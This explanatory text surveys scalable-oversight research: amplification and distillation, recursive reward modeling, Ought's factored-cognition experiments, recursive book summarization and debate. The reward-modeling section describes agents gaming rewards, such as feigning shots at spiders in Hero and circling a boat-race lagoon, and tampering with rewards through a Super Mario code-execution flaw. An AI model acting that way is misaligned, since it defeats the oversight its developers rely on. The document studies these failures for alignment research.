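Christiano had one impressive example of amplification and distillation. In October 2017 DeepMind announced AlphaGo Zero, a program that reached superhuman strength at Go without studying any human games. He called it a nice proof of concept for his strategy.

AlphaGo Zero's neural network takes a board position and guesses which move the program will end up choosing and who will win. Before each move, the program uses these guesses to guide a 1,600-step search through possible continuations, then plays the move that comes out best. Training then adjusts the network to guess the result of the search directly. Better guesses make the next search stronger, which gives the network a better target to learn from. In terms of the recursion, the network is A, the search is Amplify and the training is Distill.

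Anthony, Tian and Barber (2017), in *Thinking Fast and Slow with Deep Learning and Tree Search*, had published the same method some months earlier under the name expert iteration. They used it for Hex, a board game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board, and they measured the two steps separately. They first trained a network to imitate a search that simulated 10,000 games before every move. The network, which did no searching, won 87 of 162 games against the search it had learned from, so distillation lost almost no playing strength. They then used the network to guide a new search, which beat the original search in 97 percent of their games. Consulting the network made the search about half as fast, but that handicap was small in comparison, since doubling the number of simulations in the original search let it win only 56 percent of games against the version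 without the extra simulations.

These results are good evidence that a system can improve by alternating the two steps. Christiano considered self-play, or training against copies of oneself, incidental to such programs' success, though people often credit it. A later DeepMind program, MuZero, used the same framework on single-player games.

Iterated amplification has no equivalent of a game's final score. Somebody always wins a game of Hex or Go, even if both players move at random, and the result enters every search. This keeps the network's guesses tied to the rules of the game, however poor those guesses are at first. For H's team, what counts as a good defense of a computer network is implicit in the subquestions she asks and in how she weighs the answers. If the whole arrangement drifted toward nonsense, no final result would reveal it. When a reader raised this point, Christiano agreed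 that AlphaGo Zero was "better-grounded" than iterated amplification and more likely to be stable. He added that the worry was part of the reason for the experiments he published in 2018.

The Go analogy also leaves out the question of alignment. Alex Mennen (2018), in *A comment on the IDA-AlphaGoZero metaphor*, observed that people tend to judge a Go program only by how well it plays, without distinguishing its goal from its ability to achieve it. A stronger AlphaGo Zero is automatically a more satisfactory one. The analogy therefore supports the claim that repeated amplification can produce great ability, but it provides no evidence about whether that ability stays in the service of the person who wanted it. Christiano did not think that searching for ways to reach a simple goal in the real world would preserve alignment. He hoped to preserve it with a different kind of amplification,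 closer to letting a well-meaning person think for longer.

### Training without an answer key

Christiano, Shlegeris and Amodei (2018), in *Supervising strong learners by amplifying weak experts*, tested whether the recursion could train an AI system when nobody supplied a score or a correct answer. The system, which they called X, began as an untrained network that answered at random, so its help was useless and the team was in effect H alone.

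Their design had to deal with the cost of H's time. If H had to take part every time X needed an example to learn from, she would have to answer millions of questions. So they trained a second network, H′, to imitate her. H′ did not need to learn how to solve the problems. It only had to learn which subquestions H would ask and how she would combine the answers, which is a much simpler thing to copy. Four processes ran side by side:

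1. H answers a sample of questions with X's help. For each question she poses a subquestion, gets X's answer, poses another, and after a fixed number of these gives her final answer. The program records every decision she makes.
2. H′ trains on the records, learning to predict H's subquestions and final answers.
3. H′ takes H's place and answers a far larger number of questions with X's help. The program stores each question with the answer that came out.
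4. X trains on the stored pairs, learning to give the final answer immediately, without any subquestions.

In the recursion's terms, H′ and X together carry out Amplify, and the last process carries out Distill. All four processes run at the same time. As X improves, H′ receives new kinds of answers, so it needs fresh records from H throughout training.

X first learns to answer the simplest questions, because H can answer those without help. Once X can answer them too, H can use X to help answer slightly harder questions, which X then learns to answer. X is trained only on questions and final answers, not the subquestions, so it may end up solving a problem in a completely different way from the team that taught it. Christiano and colleagues considered this an advantage because splitting a problem into independent pieces is often an inefficient way to solve it. It also helps make X competitive,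 because the finished X is an ordinary network that answers as quickly as any other network of its size.

### Sixty-four moves in six halvings

One of their tasks shows the mechanism. It can be described with 64 numbered seats, each with a person in it. A rule sends the person in each seat to another seat or leaves her where she is, and no two people end up in the same seat. Mathematicians call such a rule a permutation and write it σ. Each time everyone moves, the person in seat *x* goes to σ(*x*). The task is to say where the person who starts in a given seat will be after many moves.

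For 64 moves, H asks where the person in seat *x* will be after 32. Suppose the answer is seat 40. H then asks where a person in seat 40 will be after 32 moves, and that answer is also the answer to the original question. In symbols,

σ⁶⁴(*x*) = σ³²(σ³²(*x*))

The same trick turns 32 moves into two lots of 16, then 16 into 8, 8 into 4, 4 into 2 and 2 into 1. After six halvings only single moves remain, and H can look those up in the rule. The questions in the experiment ranged from 2 moves to 63, and odd numbers needed one extra lookup:

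σ⁶³(*x*) = σ(σ³¹(σ³¹(*x*)))

Halving alone saves no work. The number of subquestions doubles at every level, so someone who followed all six halvings to the bottom would make 64 lookups, as many as if she had traced the moves one by one. Training saves work because once X can directly output where 32 moves lead, H needs only two of its answers to cover 64 moves.

X learned in that order. H could handle 2 or 3 moves by lookup, and the team's accuracy on these soon approached 100 percent. X learned to answer these by imitating the team, which let the team manage 4 to 7 moves, and so on up to the band from 32 to 63. In each band X was a little less accurate than the team, and the team was a little less accurate than X had been in the band below, because the team needed several of X's answers to be right at once. If X were right 98 percent of the time and its errors were independent, two answers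 in a row would both be right only 96 percent of the time. Errors passed upward in this way, but X kept practicing the easy questions while it learned the hard ones, so accuracy in the lower bands kept improving.

If the researchers had asked only about 32 moves or more, X would never have practiced the short sequences that the long ones depend on, so they drew questions equally often from each band. For a real task, somebody would have to make sure the training questions covered every subquestion H might ask, and she may not know in advance what she will ask.

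### Five tasks and what they cost

In the other four tasks, too, the input is large and H can assemble the answer from small pieces. H never saw a whole input, but she could ask for single facts about it, such as where one seat leads, and get correct replies. She had to ask X about everything else. The last column gives the number of queries to H during training.

| Task | Question | How H divides it | Queries to H |
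|---|---|---|---|
| Permutation powering | Where does repeating a rule for 64 items take item *x*? | Ask about half the number of repeats, twice in a row. | 7,000 |
| Sequential assignments | In a list of 64 definitions, many of which depend on earlier ones, what is the value of *x*? | Look up the definition of *x*, ask for the two values it uses, then combine them. | 6,000 |
| Wildcard search | A function gives −1, 0 or 1 for each string of six binary digits. What is its total over all strings that fit a pattern with blanks? | Fill the first blank with 0, then with 1, and add the two totals. | 10,000 |
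| Union find | Among 64 points in separate trees, with one labeled point in each tree, which label belongs to the tree containing *x*? | Ask for a point on the path from *x* to the label, then ask for the label of that point's tree. | 20,000 |
| Shortest path | In a network of 64 points and 128 one-way links, how far is *x* from *y*? | Ask for the first point on the way, ask how far *y* is from there, and add one. | 24,000 |

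Shortest path is less tidy than the table suggests, because the subquestion is no smaller than the original question. To find the first point on the way from *x* to *y*, H asks X that same question. She then gets a second suggestion, either by asking X again or by picking a random neighbor of *x*, and keeps whichever seems closer to *y*. X improves because H compares its guesses with alternatives.

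For comparison, Christiano and colleagues trained the same kind of network by ordinary supervised learning, giving it the correct answer to every training question. Both methods began with inputs of size 8 and moved up toward 64 as the network's accuracy improved. X learned all five tasks, at worst modestly more slowly than the supervised network. Because people won't have the correct answers for tasks beyond their ability, the aim was to match supervised learning with less information, and iterated amplification came close on these tasks.

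Iterated amplification used about twice as much computation per question as supervised learning, because H′ and X had to produce each answer before X could learn from it. But supervised learning needed tens of millions of correct answers, while iterated amplification needed between 6,000 and 24,000 queries to H. At one minute each, a person could answer those queries in 100 to 400 hours, but ten million answers would take her more than eighty years of full-time work. Christiano and colleagues warned that realistic tasks would need many more queries, since imitating H might take a good language model, but they expected decomposing a problem to remain easier to learn than solving it.

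In the experiments, H was a short program written by the researchers, not a person, and it divided every problem correctly. OpenAI said that human trainers would have added complications and that it planned to bring them in later. Christiano and colleagues stated that their results could not show whether people can divide up interesting real tasks.

The experiments partly answer the worry about stability. Training did not collapse even though X learned from a team made up largely of X itself. One precaution was to use an average of X's recent versions as the assistant instead of the newest version, which made training steadier in early trials. But the substitution also removed errors that a human would introduce. H never made a mistake, and its questions about single facts always got true replies, so errors could come only from the two networks. A person who divides a problem badly, or weighs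 the same evidence differently from one day to the next, would give X a wrong target even if neither network made an error. The tasks also share the feature that Mennen noticed in Go, because the correct answer, for example the distance between two points, is also what the user wants to know. The experiments therefore tested whether ability can grow through the recursion, but not the two premises about alignment.

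Christiano and colleagues thought real tasks could be divided too. In their example, H has to choose between two designs for a public transit system and could ask copies of X to compare the designs' usefulness, costs and risks. The copy working on cost could send questions about construction, maintenance and disruption to the city to other copies. Human organizations already divide work this way and often outperform individuals, even though their members have rival interests and need to work at the same time. Copies of X could work one after another, and each would have been trained only to answer the question it was given. The division of labor could also be inefficient. If ten copies together did only 10 percent better than one, X could still learn from the result.

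Christiano and colleagues suspected that for many important uses, developers should train X much as in RLHF rather than train it to copy the team's answers. The team would supply the judgments that a person working alone supplies in RLHF.

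## How does recursive reward modeling work, and how does it differ from amplification?

In November 2018, a month after Christiano and colleagues published their experiments, Leike and colleagues at DeepMind proposed a research agenda based on a similar use of AI assistants in *Scalable agent alignment via reward modeling*. In what they called recursive reward modeling, people train the first agents by judging what they do, and those agents then help people judge the next ones. They presented this as a set of research questions and did not claim that it would solve alignment. They considered only one agent working for one user, and set aside the question of whose preferences an AI system should follow.

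### Reward modeling without the recursion

With only one level, recursive reward modeling is reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). A reward model learns to predict the user's judgments while the agent trains, so the user is always judging the agent's current behavior.

Leike explained the purpose of reward modeling by comparing two surprises in a 2019 Future of Life Institute podcast interview, *On DeepMind, AI Safety, and Recursive Reward Modeling with Jan Leike*. OpenAI had trained an agent on a boat-racing video game that gave points for driving over markers. The agent found a lagoon where the markers kept reappearing and circled there without finishing the race. AlphaGo's 37th move was just as unexpected, but it helped win the game. A system that only imitated people would have done neither. A reward model that captured the user's goal would discourage the circling and still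 allow the move.

The user only has to judge results. Leike can tell from a video whether an agent has done a backflip, although he cannot do one himself. The agent has to discover which of its movements produced the flip, which is called the credit assignment problem. If an overseer rates each action separately, as Hugh does for Arthur, the overseer has to solve this problem instead of the agent. Leike and colleagues thought that agents trained on such ratings might be less prone to some unsafe plans, but also less ingenious. DeepMind's MONA experiments later supported the point about unsafe plans.

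The agenda rests on two assumptions. One is that a reward model can learn the user's intentions accurately enough. Most people can work out what others want, and machine learning models had already learned vague concepts, such as how cats and dogs differ in appearance, from labeled examples. If the assumption holds, agents that disable their off switch or cause needless damage need no separate fix, because the reward model will have learned that the user objects to both. Leike and colleagues point out that if acceptable behavior exists at all, a suitable reward must exist too, since the agent could be rewarded for behaving acceptably. They acknowledge that this is a weak guarantee. A network may be unable to represent that reward, or to learn it from a practical amount of feedback.

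The other assumption is that, for many tasks, evaluating an outcome is easier than producing the right behavior. The recursion depends on it.

### Judging a novel

Some outcomes are too hard for a person to judge alone, such as raw machine code or a plan to introduce a new gene into an ecosystem, where the effects could take years to appear. Recursive reward modeling starts with an agent A₁ that a person can train by herself. A₁ helps her evaluate the work of A₂, then A₂ helps her evaluate A₃, and so on. Helping to evaluate the next agent's task is different from doing an easier version of that task.

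In the paper's main example, a user wants to train an agent to write a fantasy novel. Reading a whole novel every time the agent needs feedback would take far too long, so an assistant summarizes the plot and character development, checks the spelling and grammar, and assesses the flow of the prose. Each task covers one aspect of the book and requires much less writing than the novel. Most educated people could do these tasks, so the user can train the assistant by judging its reports directly. She then uses the reports to rate the novel.

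Leike's example in the 2019 interview uses several assistants and more than one level of evaluation. An agent designs a computer chip that is too complicated for even an expert to understand fully, but the user knows what she wants from a chip. She trains one assistant to report how many calculations the chip can do per second and another to write a document about its thermal properties. If she cannot judge the thermal document, she divides that evaluation into smaller ones, and continues until she reaches tasks she can judge unaided. Training begins with those tasks and works upward. Consulting the whole tree of people and assistants about every design would be slow, so a single reward model learns to predict the resulting evaluation, and its predictions become the reward for the agent designing the chip.

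The checks have to cover everything the user cares about. If nobody checks whether the novel's plot is original, the agent may copy one. Leike and colleagues suggested that one agent could propose a list of checks and another could look for omissions. In the interview, Leike called this "very, very far future stuff". He expected human experts to write the lists and thought three to five levels would be enough for a lot of tasks.

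### Is judging easier than doing?

The second assumption holds in many everyday cases. In *Asymmetry of verification and verifier's law*, the AI researcher Jason Wei mentions sudoku, which takes much longer to solve than to check. Leike and colleagues mention scientific papers, which reviewers assess in much less time than the research took. Peer review is weaker support than sudoku, since reviewers miss errors and often disagree.

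The paper also draws on the mathematics of computation. Problems whose solutions are quick to check belong to a class called NP, and those that are quick to solve belong to a class called P. For example, known methods can take exponentially long in the worst case to find a round trip that visits every point in a network exactly once, but a proposed route is quick to check. Most experts believe that P and NP differ, so that some easily checked problems are hard to solve. However, NP contains only easily checked problems by definition, so a difference between the classes is not evidence about how many of the tasks people care about are in NP.

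Leike and colleagues note one kind of exception. If an agent answers a hard question with only yes or no, checking the answer can take as much work as finding it. They suggest that the agent also explain its answer, because an explanation is usually easier to check than to produce.

Other exceptions arise because someone who makes a thing can choose how to make it. It is easy to write a computer program that eventually stops, but no general method can determine whether an arbitrary program stops. Likewise, a programmer can write secure software by keeping to techniques she understands well, while an inspector has to deal with whatever code she is given. The inspector can reject code she doesn't understand and ask for something simpler. That protects her but makes her somewhat less competitive, because she will also reject good work.

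The recursion can rely on a weaker assumption than the general claim. If people could always tell good work from bad without help, one level of reward modeling would be enough. Leike has since said that he considers this unlikely for proposals about how to align AI, but he is more optimistic about people who have AI assistance. In his talk *Supervising AI on Hard Tasks*, he gives the example of a large body of code with many subtle bugs. People are bad at finding such bugs, but if a second model points one out, they can more easily tell whether it is real. AI-written critiques like these became the first practical step toward the recursion.

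A critic changes what the user has to decide. Suppose A₂ proposes a plan *x*, and A₁ responds with the most serious weakness it can find, *y*. Let φ(*x*, *y*) mean that the user, having considered the weakness, still accepts the plan. A₁ looks for a weakness that will make her reject it, so A₂ needs a plan that survives every objection:

∃*x* ∀*y* φ(*x*, *y*)

The symbol ∃ means "there is" and ∀ means "for every". The user doesn't have to check every possible objection, because A₁ is rewarded for bringing her the worst one. Without an assistant, the formula would be just ∃*x* φ(*x*), and she would have to judge the whole plan herself. Each further level of assistance adds another symbol, alternating between ∃ and ∀. Mathematicians can write almost every formal statement they care about with a limited number of these symbols. Leike and colleagues took this as a sign that the scheme could cover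 a very wide range of tasks. The formula describes perfect players, though. A real A₁ may miss the worst weakness, and the user may then accept a bad plan.

### Five challenges

Leike and colleagues named five problems they expected to meet as they applied reward modeling to harder tasks. They proposed remedies for each, which they described as directions to explore.

The reward model might need more feedback than people can provide. The system could ask for the user's judgment only where the reward model is most uncertain. She could also give feedback in ordinary language, or judge a novel's spelling separately from its plot. Existing films and writing contain much information about what people want, and the paper estimates that annotating every film longer than 40 minutes in the Internet Movie Database would cost about $50 million. Capable agents might need less feedback if they had already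 learned concepts such as fairness and cooperation. This seems more likely now than it did in 2018, because language models learn from enormous amounts of human writing before anyone rates their answers.

Feedback also covers only what the agent has done so far, but the reward model must score behavior the agent has never tried, and its predictions there can be far off. With the usual network designs of the time, the predicted reward would grow without limit as inputs became more extreme. If the user keeps giving feedback during training, she can judge new behavior as it appears. The reward model could also flag unfamiliar cases for her to judge, if it can detect them. Leike and colleagues did not know what a principled solution would look like.

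Reward hacking worried them most, and they called one form of it, reward gaming, possibly the greatest weakness of reward modeling. In reward gaming, the agent finds behavior that the reward model wrongly scores highly. Leike described a case from the Atari game Hero, where the player earns points by shooting spiders. The agent learned to stand close to a spider, start to shoot and then turn away. The reward model gave it credit for a hit, but the spider survived, so the agent could do it again. Such loopholes matter most when the reward model has stopped learning. In experiments on Atari games, researchers froze a finished reward model and trained a new agent against it. The reward model's scores kept rising while the agent's real score collapsed. Continuing feedback helps here too, because a person who sees the agent shooting past spiders can mark it down.

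The agent might instead interfere with the process that produces its reward, which the paper calls reward tampering. *Super Mario World* has a flaw that lets a player run arbitrary code from within the game, so an agent could in theory give itself a higher score. A more accurate reward model would not prevent this. Leike and colleagues recommended more secure software, and agents that plan by scoring possible futures with their current reward model. Such an agent gains nothing by planning to change its reward, because it judges the change by its current reward.

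Some mistakes are too harmful to learn from by trial and error, such as a personal assistant sending a damaging email or a cooking robot poisoning someone. The user could instead give feedback on imagined situations, perhaps described in words, much as people learn about dangers from stories. An agent that plans ahead could then reject a disastrous action before taking it. Leike and colleagues also suggested blocking some actions outright, since an agent may accept even a large penalty if it expects a larger reward afterwards. Other agents could search for situations in which the first one would fail, so that the user can add those cases to its training.

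Finally, an agent can have the right reward and still learn the wrong behavior. Its rewards may come too rarely to learn from, or it may never try the actions that would earn the most. Leike and colleagues called this the reward-result gap. They hoped to narrow it with the same search for failures, better estimates of uncertainty, and networks that generalize more like people do. They also suggested adjusting the reward to suit the agent's weaknesses, for instance to keep the agent well away from unsafe situations.

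### Leike's own doubts

A year after the paper, Leike told the Future of Life Institute that the recursive part was still "only in the idea stage". He thought its prospects depended on how well reward modeling works at one level and whether errors build up when the levels are stacked.

He was partly encouraged, because his team was training agents to follow instructions in three-dimensional environments and he said reward modeling had handled every problem they had tried. Results from nine Atari games, reproduced in the 2018 paper, were more mixed. The learned reward matched the real score well in games such as Beamrider, Hero and Q*bert, and poorly in Private Eye, Breakout and Montezuma's Revenge. Hero is the game with the spiders, so a reward model can evidently agree with the true score over ordinary play and still contain a loophole that an agent will find.

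His team had done little work on the buildup of errors. People make mistakes when they train the lowest assistants, and those assistants distort the training of the level above. If each level lost 5 percent of the accuracy of the one below, five levels would leave 77 percent of the original accuracy. BlueDot Impact, which runs courses on AI, gives the example of an assistant that tells users what they want to hear and so helps to train a worse agent above it. The levels might also correct each other. Leike and colleagues suggested using groups of agents instead of single agents, or training agents to look for mistakes. They argued that if the errors stay within bounds and each round of reward modeling produces an aligned agent, an induction like Christiano's would show that the whole hierarchy is aligned.

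Testing this was difficult in 2019 because a good task had to be too hard for people to judge unaided, yet easy enough for the AI systems of the day. Leike considered a chess task in which amateurs would decide whether a position was checkmate, with help from an assistant that colored the squares under threat. He expected little from it because programs could already play chess, and simpler experiments could show how an agent copes with occasional wrong feedback.

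Leike saw limits that better experiments would not remove. He thought the method might be a poor fit for moral philosophy, because the field offers so few hard facts to build on. A user could judge whether a book of moral philosophy was original, interesting and intuitively plausible, but he did not know how she would judge whether it had changed her values in the right direction. He also considered it an open question whether training might produce mesa-optimizers, which are systems with goals of their own, and wanted to see someone demonstrate that it could.

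### Comparison with amplification

Leike and colleagues contrast their scheme with one in which a model learns to copy an expert's reasoning. They illustrate this copying with the question of how many pineapples there are in Denmark. An expert might ask how many people live there, how many pineapples each person eats in a year and how long a pineapple stays in storage. If six million people eat two a year each, and a pineapple spends a week in storage, there are about 230,000 pineapples in the country at any time. The model learns to generate such subquestions and combine the answers. A second model can then learn to give the result directly, as X did in the amplification experiments.

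With recursive reward modeling, nobody has to show the agent how to reach an estimate. The agent might work from shipping records, or use a method the expert would not have thought of. People divide up the evaluation rather than the task, so one assistant could check the shipping figures while another checks the arithmetic. They train a reward model to predict their assisted judgment, and the agent may earn that reward however it can.

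This affects what the system can discover. In imitative amplification, X learns to give the answer the team reached. In recursive reward modeling, an agent can get more reward by doing better than anything the team would have produced, as long as the team can recognize the improvement. But people may not know how the agent did it. Leike and colleagues thought that imitating expert reasoning might produce systems that are easier to understand and trust, but that it might not be economically competitive. Their own scheme also lets users judge the agent's reasoning, though this is hard when nobody can interpret the agent.

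Recursive reward modeling is closer to the approval-based version of amplification, which Christiano preferred. *An overview of 11 proposals for building safe advanced AI* lists imitative amplification, approval-based amplification and recursive reward modeling as three separate proposals. The last two both train a system using the judgments of people who have AI assistants. The main difference is that people in Christiano's version judge an action before its results are known, while Leike's users evaluate outcomes.

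A reader of the 2018 paper asked whether recursive reward modeling was simply part of Christiano's program. Leike answered that he wasn't entirely sure, because when his team developed the idea, they had understood amplification to mean something quite different, the imitation of expert reasoning. If the term was as broad as it now seemed, it also covered AlphaGo, and it wasn't obvious to him what it would exclude. Christiano replied that he did use the term that broadly, for any procedure that alternates amplification and distillation. He said recursive reward modeling fit that description, although he understood that DeepMind had arrived at it mostly independently. The paper calls recursive reward modeling an instance of iterated amplification.

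In 2019 Leike said the difference was largely one of emphasis. OpenAI and Ought, a non-profit that studied how to divide up reasoning, focused mostly on systems that answer questions. Leike wanted to train agents that take long sequences of actions, because he expected people to build such agents.

Christiano gave a deeper reason for grouping the proposals in his 2021 conversation with Filan. Suppose people train a new system only when they and their existing assistants are together at least as capable as the system will be. Tracing that training backward breaks the hardest task any system learned into easier tasks, and those into still easier ones, until a person can do each piece alone. Christiano regarded this as a crude upper bound on what amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate could achieve, though he said others might dispute it.

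Surprising solutions can still fall within the bound. If a person can recognize a good answer, enough people trying one possibility after another will eventually find it, so a search always divides into small pieces. Knowledge of the world is harder to get this way. People who have never seen or read about the Eiffel Tower cannot work out its height by splitting the question into smaller ones, but a neural network may have learned it from its training data.

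## Can hard tasks be broken into pieces that people can judge?

Factored cognition is the hypothesis that people can do hard thinking by splitting it into small pieces, each done by someone who sees only that piece. Ought (2018) set up a project of that name to test whether people who don't see the whole problem can answer difficult questions together.

Factored cognition requires each piece of a task to be self-contained. Someone who receives one piece of a physics problem should be able to finish it without seeing the whole problem, or even knowing that it concerns physics. Ordinary organizations also divide their work, but their members usually know what it is for. An engineer who designs a battery for an electric car, for example, knows that it will go into a car.

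Amplification, recursive reward modeling and debate all depend on some version of the hypothesis. In amplification, people divide up a task, and in recursive reward modeling, they divide up its evaluation. In debate, two AI systems divide up an argument until the judge can check one small claim. If hard work cannot be divided like this, the methods might still produce well-behaved systems, but those systems would be weaker than ones trained some other way and would fail Christiano's test of competitiveness. The pieces also have to be short, because developers can collect many examples of what a person does in ten minutes but very few of what she does in ten years.

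The 2018 amplification experiments did not test the hypothesis, because a program written by the researchers divided every problem correctly. Ought tested it with people.

### Programming in ten-minute shifts

Ought's first tools included Mosaic, an app built around one particular way of structuring shared reasoning. Ought then built a looser one, Relay, which set a strict time limit for each person but did not require anyone to divide up the work (Ought, 2018). From September to November 2018, players used the relay format on math puzzles that required writing a program. Each player had ten minutes, then handed the code and notes to someone who had not seen them before.

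One puzzle of suitable size is to find the smallest cube for which exactly five arrangements of its digits are cubes. For example, three arrangements of the digits of 41,063,625 are cubes, including the number itself, which is 345 cubed. A good programmer might solve the puzzle in a few hours, but would barely have time to choose an approach in ten minutes.

*Solving Math Problems by Relay* (Goldhaber and Evans, 2020) reports that the groups solved some of the problems, but less efficiently than one person working alone. One player later said that he sometimes opened a ten-page document that recorded everything earlier players had tried but gave no clear next step, and reading it used up his ten minutes. He made the most progress when somebody had left a task he could do without understanding the whole problem, such as writing a fast test for whether a number is prime.

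His best turns were therefore those closest to factored cognition, but the format didn't ensure such turns. Each player inherited the entire problem and its history, so the experiment mainly tested how well people hand over unfinished work. Goldhaber concluded little about the larger hypothesis because he couldn't tell whether the difficulty came from the problems, the teams or the software. Being slower than one person is also a weak objection, because iterated amplification can tolerate an inefficient team as long as it eventually reaches the answer.

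### Judging film reviews one step at a time

In 2019 Ought switched from asking groups to solve problems to asking them to evaluate an expert's work, which is closer to recursive reward modeling. By October, more than 60 participants were working on the experiments for over 150 hours a week in total.

*Evaluating Arguments One Step at a Time* (Ought, 2020) used film reviews by the critic Roger Ebert. An expert read a whole review and made a claim about it that she considered at least 90 percent likely to be true, or at least 90 percent likely to be false. One claim was that the film took a progressive stance on gender relations. Whether or not she believed the claim, she then argued for it using subclaims and short quotations from the review. A second expert chose other quotations to rebut each step.

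Some judges saw the main claim with its subclaims and estimated how likely the claim was if the subclaims were true. Others saw one subclaim with its quotations. None of them saw the review itself. At least four people judged each step, and the argument passed only if every step did. The analysis covers 49 arguments, 24 for true claims and 25 for false ones, and Ought collected 2,722 judgments in all.

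Ought turned several people's estimates into a verdict on each step by choosing which estimate to use, such as the median or one near the bottom, and how high it had to be for the step to pass. Precision is the share of accepted claims that were true, and recall is the share of true claims that were accepted. The table gives the results for the choices with the highest recall that kept precision above 80 percent.

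| What the judges evaluated | Precision | Recall | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The claim alone | 100% | 8% | 55% |
| The claim with quotations | 82% | 36% | 65% |
| The claim with subclaims, and each subclaim with quotations | 91% | 42% | 69% |

Judges who saw only the claim were guessing, with a median estimate of 50 percent for both true and false claims. The perfect precision in the first row is based on only two accepted claims. When judges saw the full argument, the method accepted eleven claims, ten of them true, but rejected fourteen other true claims.

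These figures make the method look better than it is because Ought picked the best settings for each row after seeing the data. For the full arguments, the best setting used almost the lowest estimate anyone gave for a step and required it to exceed 23 percent. With the estimate a quarter of the way up the range and a threshold of 50 percent, precision fell to 60 percent and accuracy to 59 percent. Always answering "false" would have been right 51 percent of the time. Ought also could not show that the full arguments worked better than quotations alone. That comparison matters most for factored cognition because a deep tree of people has no advantage over a shallow one if the extra levels don't help.

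Ought examined the mistakes individually. In one case the false claim was that a film featured a group of high-school activists. The supporting quotations called the characters "rich kids angry at their parents" and "slumming brats". Someone who read the whole review would learn that these were immature adults, and that one of them had finished college. For a claim *S*, a misleading quotation *q* and the full text *t*, Ought described the pattern as

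P(*S* | *q*) > 0.6 but P(*S* | *q*, *t*) < 0.1

The context that corrected the impression was often spread across a review of about 5,000 characters, but a rebuttal quotation was limited to about 200.

Another false claim was that a reviewer was glad a film's political statement had reached the world although China had banned the film. The four subclaims mentioned the film's politics, its reception and the reviewer's excitement that it was spreading. None showed that he was excited because of the politics, and in fact he cared about the film's artistic treatment of history. The judges missed this gap in the argument. The second expert couldn't point it out because her rebuttals had to be quotations, and a quotation couldn't show that a step was missing. Under the settings Ought used for this analysis, overlooked gaps contributed to eight of the nine false claims that passed.

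Some of these failures came from the rules, and Ought could have fixed them, for instance by letting the second expert write objections in her own words. Others are harder to fix, because a review may show that a film is good through two paragraphs of description in which no single sentence is strong evidence. Six of the twelve true claims that failed rested on evidence that was ambiguous or indirect in this way.

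Ought concluded that the method could distinguish some valid arguments from invalid ones, but was brittle because people disagreed so much about the same step. It hoped eventually to use arguments five levels deep about whole collections of books. This would be difficult because every step must pass. If judges independently approve 99 percent of sound steps, an argument with 100 sound steps will pass only 37 percent of the time.

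### From experiments to Elicit

Ought had already begun to study whether language models could break up the tasks. In 2019 its models reached 30 percent accuracy on Complex Web Questions, a set of factual questions that take several steps to answer. Ought later built Elicit, a research assistant that helps people review scientific literature, and described it as an implementation of factored cognition.

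Ought designed Elicit to supervise the process of reasoning rather than its outcome. A user who asks for a literature review can't quickly judge the finished answer, but she can check whether the assistant found a relevant paper and reported its result correctly. Ought argued that supervising the process would support open-ended reasoning better in the short run and alignment better in the long run. The switch to Elicit also replaced hours of participants' work with computation. Elicit did not settle the hypothesis, because a product can be useful if it divides one kind of task well, while iterated amplification requires that nearly every important task can be divided.

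### Summarizing books a page at a time

OpenAI tested a task with an obvious way to divide it. Wu, Ouyang and colleagues (2021), in *Recursively Summarizing Books with Human Feedback*, trained versions of GPT-3, a large language model, to summarize novels. Leike and Christiano managed the team, and the project combined their two proposals by using amplification's tree of subtasks and having models trained on the lower tasks help people give feedback on the higher ones.

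A simple program cut each book into about 200 passages. The model summarized every passage, then summarized groups of ten to thirteen summaries, and continued upward until one summary covered the book. This usually produced a tree with four levels, counting the passages. For context, the model also received its summaries of earlier parts of the book.

People first wrote summaries for the model to imitate, then compared pairs of its own summaries for RLHF. At every level they judged a summary only against the text or summaries it was made from, so they never had to read the book. Reading a whole book took a labeler more than twelve hours, and with the additional time needed to summarize it, the work took over fifty times as long as one of the small tasks.

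Wu and colleagues tested the model on the 40 most popular books of 2020 on Goodreads, which were too recent to be in GPT-3's training data. Two people read each book, wrote their own summaries and rated the model's from 1 to 7. Just over 5 percent of the best model's summaries received a 6, and just over 15 percent received a 5. The human summaries sometimes received these scores too, but were much better on average. The model's summaries often read like lists of events and left out important details. Its best summary of Barack Obama's *A Promised Land* covered his health care law, the Deepwater Horizon oil spill and the raid on Osama bin Laden, but omitted his childhood, his marriage and his rise in politics, which took up most of the best human summary.

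Whole-book summaries received much lower ratings than any of the separate tasks because mistakes accumulated between levels, and an error in summarizing one passage could reach the final summary. In one passage of *Pride and Prejudice*, a man asks for the heroine's hand. The chapter makes clear that he wants a dance, but the model was given only the passage and wrote that he asked for her hand in marriage. A labeler at the next level would see a clear, plausible sentence and have no reason to question it.

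Leike and colleagues had proposed assistants that help a person judge the real task. Such assistants would have let the labeler go back to the novel when a summary seemed odd. Wu and colleagues thought this might have reduced the buildup of errors, but they didn't try it, partly because their models could read only 2,048 tokens at once, or roughly 1,500 words. Later language models can take in an entire novel, so they no longer need it split into passages. A person still needs the passages to check the summary without reading for twelve hours.

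Other information is lost even when nobody makes a mistake. If a novel builds resentment between two characters through dozens of tiny details, each may be too minor to include in the summary of its passage, so the theme never reaches the final summary. A detail in a mystery may seem trivial until the last chapter. Ought's judges had the same difficulty with film reviews.

Training on the higher levels brought little benefit. Models trained on only the first group of passages and the task directly above them did about as well on whole books as models trained on the full tree. The last full-tree model was noticeably worse than the one before it, and Wu and colleagues could not explain the decline. One possible cause was that people agreed less about which summary was better when the summaries they worked from were incoherent, which made the training signal noisier toward the top of the tree.

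The project showed that people can usefully train a model on a task that they don't have time to judge as a whole. It provides much less evidence about the general hypothesis, because one program divided every book in the same way. To divide up a research project or an infrastructure bill, someone first has to find the right questions.

### Debate

*AI safety via debate* (Irving, Christiano and Amodei, 2018) proposed another way to have people judge small pieces of a hard task. Two AI systems give competing answers and criticize each other's arguments. A person decides which one won, and training rewards the winner. The hope is that telling the truth is the best strategy, because an opponent can expose a lie.

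The AI researcher Beth Barnes used the choice of where to travel to explain to Filan how debate differs from amplification. In debate, two models each suggest a destination and attack the other's suggestion, whereas in amplification a person hands parts of the problem to assistants. The debaters concentrate on the points where they disagree, so the judge follows a single path through the tree of subquestions instead of examining all of it.

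Suppose one system writes a large change to a company's software and the other reviews it. The reviewer says that a function returns the wrong value for a certain input. The first system defends the result by tracing the function step by step. The reviewer then objects to one step, which relies on a library of existing code. The first system cites the library's documentation, and the reviewer replies that the company is running a different version. A person can settle the debate by looking up the version, without understanding the rest of the program.

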